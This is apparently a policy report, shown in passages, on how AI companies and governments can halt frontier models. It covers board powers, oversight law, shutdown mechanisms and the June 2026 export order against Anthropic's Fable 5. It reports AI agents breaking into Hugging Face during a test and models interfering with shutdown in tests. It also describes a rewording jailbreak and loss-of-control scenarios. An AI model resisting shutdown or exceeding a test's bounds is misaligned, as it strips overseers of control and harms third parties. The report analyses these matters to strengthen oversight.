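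According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. That example fits the record of 2026, when companies stopped without an agreement. But it doesn't resolve the worry about longer stops, and a joint pause without Meta would give Meta the advantage the others fear.

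Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was time to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could give them a place to coordinate. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested a simpler step in which Anthropic would release no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another company caught up. Anthropic could announce this without negotiating a contract, but a public offer to hold back for as long as a rival does might attract a competition authority's attention.

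## Who inside an AI company can order a stop, and who answers for it?

A company can keep its promise to stop only if someone inside it has the authority to halt the work and uses it. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". About two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's latest corporate restructuring, assembled this timeline from public disclosures. The group couldn't establish whether the directors responsible for safety had heard about the earlier warning signs.

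### Who decides at each company

At OpenAI, a panel of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, decide together whether to go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. In 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors, usually learn of the two executives' decisions afterward.

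Google DeepMind publishes the least on this question. Its framework leaves approval of safety cases to an "appropriate" governance body, and the February 2025 version listed several internal councils as examples. DeepMind once sought a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. No trust or foundation oversees the company, so Google and its parent, Alphabet, have final authority.

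| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Can overrule | The board; a nonprofit committee can also halt a release | The board, through its general authority over the company | Google's and Alphabet's leadership |
| Chooses the directors | The OpenAI nonprofit | The trust elects a majority; the founders dominate other votes | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders |
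| Not public | The contract and board resolution that define the committee's powers | The trust agreement | Which body decides in a given case, and who can overrule it |

These rules mainly cover whether a model may go ahead. They contain much less about who can halt a system that is already misbehaving, although OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts has begun to address this.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

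In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company mainly by choosing who ran it. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to leave. They included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

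The directors had acted lawfully. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss Altman, though his conduct didn't require it. But the directors didn't control what made the company valuable. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have carried on much the same work at Microsoft. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and investors pressed for Altman's return to protect their stakes. Some of the staff feared that OpenAI would collapse. SarkariForms quotes a former employee's testimony that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

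The directors were like a regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down. They explained so little that employees had to either trust a leader they knew or believe an accusation they couldn't check.

If the board had instead held back one model until a safety review was complete, the staff would have kept their jobs and their share sale, and Microsoft would have faced only a delay. The directors would have needed to show that a review was missing, which is much easier than persuading 700 people that their chief executive was untrustworthy. They could also have lifted the hold without anyone having to resign.

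In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer contended that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to distrust Altman. If every release had needed the board's written approval, a false assurance would have been less useful, because the model would have stayed on hold until the directors saw the review.

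Even so, a release veto wouldn't have settled the dispute. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Directors can't know which releases to block if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

### The narrower power OpenAI has now

Two years later, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and it accepted conditions in return. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must also give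 the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as the directors. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors.

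One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial is some evidence against this. He said the committee had formally requested delays to two models, had delayed others by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. But OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or how long they were delayed, so the delays might have made little difference to the business.

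The power to halt a release also wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing models. The committee would have had to rely on its broader approval right, and the contract defining that right is secret. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own.

The committee's independence is also limited. Every member except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so if the committee overruled the company, most members would be overruling their own board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, says the overlap also undermines the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors. The 2025 terms gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. By September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI hadn't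 named one.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a power closer to the one OpenAI's board used in 2023. Its trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, hold a single share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The published policy doesn't let them halt a model either. To stop one against his wishes, they would have to persuade or replace enough directors, who would then have to overrule him.

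The directors elected by Anthropic's trust might not have the votes to order a stop. Before the company filed to list its shares, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had voted for a stop and the other three against, he could have decided the matter, unless a conflict-of-interest rule prevented him.

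HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, describes a similar balance after the listing. The trust chooses three directors and other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The trust agreement is secret, so outsiders can't check how easy that would be.

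The trustees also have a milder option that doesn't threaten anyone's job. Anthropic's policy entitles them to request an outside review of its risk reports, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust elected.

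### When directors fail to act

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders have been able to sue if directors set up no system for reporting serious problems, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. These claims usually fail because shareholders have to show bad faith, and a careless or mistaken decision isn't enough.

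In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about listeria, but the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report such problems to it and no regular discussion of food safety. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and underwent inspections. The court held that this didn't show the directors had tried to monitor safety themselves.

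The Boeing case is closer to a decision about whether to stop an AI system. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors, who had no committee on aircraft safety. According to the complaint, the directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash and didn't consider grounding the fleet until after the second. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Neither court found any director liable, since both rulings decided only whether the allegations, if true, justified a lawsuit.

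A written stop rule would make some of these claims harder to bring and others easier. A company with a rule, a safety committee and regular reports can easily show that its directors tried to oversee the danger, which Blue Bell's directors could not show. But if the directors learn that a model has met the written trigger and do nothing, they can't easily say they saw no warning. Without a written trigger, they could say the evidence was ambiguous and they made a business judgement.

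This works only if the rule is specific and the board receives evidence that a model met the trigger. Breaking a voluntary policy is also not automatically bad faith, so directors who record a serious reason for doing so would probably be safe. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend vague triggers.

A legal duty would be harder to set aside, because directors who knowingly let a company break the law act in bad faith. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, but Not For Private Gain notes that this framework omits OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. SB 53 may therefore not bind OpenAI to its clearest promise to stop.

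Oversight suits have other limits. Any damages go to the company, often years later, and a company that profited from ignoring a danger may have no loss to recover. The shareholders who could sue may also want the company to carry on.

Public benefit corporations don't solve this. Only shareholders, not the people harmed by such a company, can sue it for neglecting its public purpose. They need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, courts accept a decision made by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The directors of Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, could therefore lawfully give considerable weight to the cost of a stop.

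OpenAI's directors can't use that defence on safety issues, because the 2025 terms exclude shareholders' financial interests. State officials can also hold the nonprofit to account. The Delaware attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" under its mission. California can take disputes over its agreement to court.

### What outsiders can see and compel

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed among their staff might see a dangerous test result the day it appears, but they couldn't order a stop. The company also decides what access they get, unless a contract or law guarantees it. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill could become too deferential to it, as some bank supervisors have. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor, who found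 that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks they oversaw.

Auditors usually see less of the daily work but can follow a fixed standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. This audit would show whether a developer had broken its commitments, but not whether those commitments were too weak. For the largest developers, licensed verifiers would also judge whether the safeguards and internal governance were adequate. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if models they had approved proved unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

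Employees may know about a problem before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to directors. Anthropic's policy also promises protection from retaliation, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These rules protect employees who report danger but don't give them the authority to stop work, which oil rig workers have.

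The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has a similar gap. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee is supposed to receive reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention a power to halt a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method.

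The accord could still make directors easier to hold to account, because a committee that receives an auditor's warning can't later claim it didn't know. The larger weakness is that the people who can best see a danger usually can't order a stop, and those who can may hear about it late. OpenAI could reduce this problem without a new law by having its embedded evaluators report directly to Kolter's committee, and by giving the committee, which already has explicit power to halt releases, the same power over training and testing.

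## How is an AI system shut down in practice, and when would that fail?

A director or minister who orders a stop depends on engineers to carry it out. The engineers can close one customer's account, withdraw a model from everyone, or cut the electricity to a building. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early version of this graduated approach, sorts the steps a developer can take after releasing a model into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one of its examples, a company combines these steps by keeping its newest model running only for customers whose safety depends on it and moving everyone else to an older one.

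### From one account to the power supply

The table lists seven stopping points, from narrow to broad. The speeds are rough estimates for a well-prepared operator, counted from the moment someone gives the order.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Seconds to minutes | The customer's harmless work |
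| A capability, such as web browsing | The developer | Minutes if a switch exists, weeks if the model needs retraining | Every product that relies on the capability |
| A model version | The developer and any company that hosts a copy | Minutes to hours | Products built around that version |
| All inference | The developer and its hosts | Minutes to hours | All of the developer's AI services |
| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Little outside the company |
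| A computing cluster | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Other work on the same machines |
| The power supply | The data centre's operator or the electricity company | Seconds, once backup power is off too | Everything in the building |

Closing an account is enough when the danger comes from one customer, but not when the fault lies in the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the steps that platforms hosting models can take, from slowing a customer's access to closing the whole platform. It rates these steps as ready to use against ordinary users who misbehave, but inadequate against someone who can retrain a highly capable model for their own purposes.

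Customers may be unable to shut down an AI system that runs on their supplier's machines. For this reason, some companies now ask their suppliers for a contractual right to stop AI features, according to a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

A developer can immediately block a model's access to the web or filter out dangerous answers. Removing an ability from the model itself is slower because it requires more training, then tests to check that the repair worked and caused no new faults. O'Brien and colleagues add that the usual training method only steers a model away from dangerous answers, so the ability may still be there.

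Companies have withdrawn whole models quickly when few people relied on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to do this once other businesses have built products on a model. If the cause of a fault is unclear, the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too, since they could have the same problem.

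Engineers can pause even a large training run and restart it later, because the software regularly saves the run's state at a *checkpoint*. They lose only the work done since the last one. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes controls that quickly reduce the electricity AI chips use, and software that pauses less important jobs. Engineers developed these methods to help electricity grids when power is short. A data centre could probably use the same controls to slow a suspect system while its other work continued.

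Shutting down an AI cluster affects more people if it shares a building with other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests unplugging only certain chips or servers, which inspectors could confirm with cameras or a visit. It also recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, so that cutting their power wouldn't interrupt unrelated services.

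Perez points out that cutting the power, which looks like the surest method, may corrupt the system's logs and does nothing about effects outside the building. Without logs, investigators may never find out whether the danger was real, and an executive who ordered the stop would find it harder to defend the decision. Perez also found that no law or standard in force provides for stopping an AI system at its servers, chips or power supply, and the measures in the American bill don't either. Export controls restrict who can buy chips, but not what the owner does with them afterwards.

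*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks shutdown measures by severity, including some that reach beyond a single company. The mildest class affects at most one data centre. The next includes disrupting networks and shutting down cloud regions, which are groups of data centres serving one area. The most severe is a widespread shutdown of power and production, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve this last measure for an imminent danger that humanity would lose control of its future.

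Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to need a measure between the first class and the second. An incident that has outgrown one data centre would probably involve many, so officials might have to go from closing one building to shutting down a large part of a country's computing. The Chinese stock market had a similar problem in 2016, when a much harsher trading halt followed a brief one too closely. Officials may hesitate at such a jump, even if they were willing to take every earlier step.

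### Where a central switch doesn't reach

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. Openly released and stolen models fail the second condition. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because a developer can do little to enforce restrictions on them.

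Cloud companies can partly fill this gap. Serving a large model to many users takes a lot of chips, most of which are in data centres, so a cloud company could switch off a stolen copy that the developer can't reach, much as a web host can take down a site without knowing who owns it. But someone would first have to trace the harm to that company, and O'Brien and colleagues say the tools for this need more work. Smaller models are even harder to stop because they can run on personal devices. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and physical networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

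A developer may also have chosen to let another company run its model. Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, for example, offers some of Anthropic's Claude models. *Beyond Training* reports that Google has special terms for the most capable of them, which cover consent to use those models and how to revoke that consent. Such terms matter because an order to the developer may achieve little if the host has no duty to cooperate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend requiring any partner that holds a model's weights to carry out the developer's decisions to restrict the model.

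An American developer can switch off its own service on machines it rents in foreign data centres, but an American official generally can't give orders to a foreign company running its own model. Gruetzemacher writes that responding to a system spread across borders would require either coordinating internationally or violating another country's sovereignty. A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Such a guide could help Chinese officials act on a warning from abroad, but it doesn't require them to trust the warning.

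Vermeer (2025), a researcher at RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice to stop an AI system worldwide. He found significant limitations and risks in every option, including shutting down the internet. A government is therefore likely to depend on other countries' cooperation when a domestic shutdown is not enough.

Sometimes engineers can reach the system but can't safely stop it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that is driving, where a specialised system has to take over after a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on a substitute in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The substitute has to be ready before the emergency, because a hospital that has stopped training people to do a task can't quickly hire staff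 who know how to do it. Developers may also face pressure to restart too early if their service contracts guarantee a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an exception for emergencies, which would be easy to write in advance but might be hard to add after an outage has begun.

In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Gruetzemacher recommends that if an emergency switch is compromised, the system should end up disconnected rather than left running. That is sensible for a test system in a laboratory, but disconnecting a model that helps run a power grid could cause another emergency, so the operator would need a substitute ready before adopting this rule.

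### Detection, decision and execution

The time needed to stop a system has three parts. *Detection* lasts from the start of the problem until someone knows which system is causing it. *Decision* lasts until someone with the authority to stop the system gives the order, and *execution* lasts until the system has stopped. Granting emergency powers in advance shortens only the decision.

The Hugging Face incident shows how long a developer can take to detect that its own models are behind an attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the attack began on July 11, 2026, and that Hugging Face had ended it by July 13, two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging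 Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's recognition of the link to July 20, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

The victim noticed the attack quickly, but tracing it took much longer, so until July 20 a minister with full power to shut down the responsible system wouldn't have known which company to call. Participants had the same difficulty in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*. They played members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind it emerged as a key need.

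Suppose a government without advance powers needs 48 hours to find a legal basis and give an order, while one with such powers needs an hour. Carrying out the order takes another hour in both cases. The table combines these invented figures with the nine days (216 hours) that detection took in July, and compares the results with a case where better monitoring finds the source within an hour.

| | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total hours |
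|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 216 | 48 | 1 | 265 |
| Advance authority only | 216 | 1 | 1 | 218 |
| Better monitoring only | 1 | 48 | 1 | 50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Advance authority alone cuts the total by 18 percent, and better monitoring alone cuts it by 81 percent. The attack lasted about two days, so authority alone would not have affected it, and monitoring alone would have produced an order at about the time it ended. Stopping it early would have required both. A government that can't fund both at once should probably fund monitoring first, but a fast decision becomes more valuable once detection is fast.

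A developer doesn't need a new law to stop its own system, so OpenAI could have made the decision in much less than 48 hours. That makes detection even more important inside a company. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company was judging its own safeguards after the fact, but if it is right, extending its existing monitoring to internal tests would have been a large improvement.

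Outsiders are less able to detect a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Late detection can make the other two stages pointless, because containment may fail if a system has already gained control of significant resources.

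One drawback of better monitoring is that staff must deal with false alarms. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would receive 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, ruling them out would take 50 hours of staff time a day. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who see too many false alarms begin to assume every alert is false. They suggest setting a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

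Officials can easily lose days at the decision stage. Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and CNAS (2025), an American policy institute, recommends contingency plans so that the government can act faster. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so an official with all the necessary powers could still spend a day deciding whether the situation was serious enough to use them.

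In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a well-prepared company's model begins to give strange answers at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit soon cuts off most customers. The security team needs until 5 a.m. to conclude that someone or something has broken into the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan allows the team's leader to order a full shutdown without waking anyone. The plan removes most of the delay in deciding, but the team still needs up to four hours to understand the problem. The automatic limit restricts the damage in the meantime.

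Some failures would be too fast even for a team like this. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents of this kind, in which systems react to one another faster than people can follow. The breaker separates the systems, and the operator can reset it soon afterwards. If a system is actively working against its operators, he prefers measures that people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have confirmed the threat is gone. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

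The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would give monitoring more time to work. The weak point may then be carrying out the shutdown, especially for businesses that use AI agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey and had forecast 60 percent, sells security products and so benefits from alarming figures. Even so, an organisation that hasn't tested its off switch may not discover that it doesn't work until an emergency.

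Staff can also detect suspicious activity and still not act on it. On June 27, OpenAI staff found the source of such activity but saw no need to stop the test. The company was already free to halt it, so faster monitoring or broader powers would have made little difference at that point. A written rule requiring a pause until someone had explained the activity might have helped.

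## What happened when the US government took two models offline in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline in a single evening. The United States had no law for shutting down AI systems, so officials had to improvise an emergency stop from powers that Congress had granted to keep sensitive American technology away from foreign adversaries.

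### Three days online, nineteen days off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

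Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, or way past a model's safeguards. By Friday, June 12, officials wanted the model withdrawn, and one told Axios that they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

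The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, which had been public for three days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the public lost access.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had a substitute. But software that automatically switches to the newest model may have been sending requests to Fable 5 without its users knowing, so Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace such connections and record when they cut them. The shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's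 Mythos* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, also described the technique as simple. By her account in Fortune (2026), the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities, and it refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but they got around the refusal by wording the request differently.

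In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration.

Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration issued the order "reluctantly". An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

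These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may well have refused to withdraw a model within 90 minutes over a flaw it considered minor, and officials may have seen that refusal as reckless. The two sides mainly disagree about how much harm the shutdown could prevent. In the formula for when a stop is justified, *p* > *C* / (*eL*), Anthropic was arguing that *e* was close to zero, because attackers could get the same help from other models that stayed online. Officials could answer that a few simple examples don't show the most a technique can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a request that got past Fable 5's classifiers might have achieved much more against a harder target.

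Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities of that kind, but it was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake. The government doesn't appear to have published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

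Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the evaluations. According to Anthropic, researchers there have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate, though they may have concluded this only after it was issued.

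### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter was an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It didn't require Anthropic to switch anything off. BIS can send such a letter without consulting the public first, and the licence requirement applies at once. BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

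Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg News report carried by NewsTimes. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Blocking users outside the United States wouldn't have been enough, because under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore couldn't serve a Canadian student in Boston, and serving an American on holiday in Toronto would still have been an export to Canada. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. The order also covered its own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents,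 and Rozenshtein points out that this could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

How severe the measure was thus depended more on Anthropic's record-keeping than on how dangerous the models were. A company that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans, even if its model were riskier. The wording also made it unclear who was responsible for the outage, since officials could say they had only restricted foreign access, and Anthropic could say it had no choice.

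The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. Until then, outsiders relied on Anthropic's description of the order and on what officials told reporters. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions.

### Did the order exceed export law?

Export rules apply to technology that someone sends abroad or releases to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model probably involves neither. A customer types a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. BIS also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

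The essay says the government could respond by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. But the deemed export rule already excludes *object code*, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay therefore finds little reason to treat a model's answers as a release just because they can be used for distillation.

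The order also didn't match the rules it cited. One of them covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreigners and didn't identify any such use.

Rozenshtein made the best case for the government a day before Bloomberg published the letter, calling its legal framework "facially plausible". Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include tools for cyberattacks. If a foreign user could get instructions for building such a tool from Fable 5, those instructions might be a controlled export. The government could then justify blocking all foreign access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's classifiers couldn't be relied on to stop such answers. The order's legality would then depend largely on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

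This argument avoids the problem of what counts as a release, because an answer clearly reaches the user. But the letter, when it became public, named the models themselves rather than any type of answer. The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, since the weights are the technology. It is much weaker for the public, whose inclusion made the order so drastic.

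The House has acted as though export control law doesn't cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Nobody tested these arguments in court. Legion, a California legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. It claimed to have "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic didn't join the suit. A week later the government had lifted the controls, and Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic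 Embargo Is Lifted*. There is no public sign of another challenge to the order.

### The order measured as a stop power

The table sets the order against the six parts of a stop power.

| Part | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No stated reason; the letter cited rules on military intelligence and emerging technology |
| Holder | The Commerce Secretary, without formal approval from other departments |
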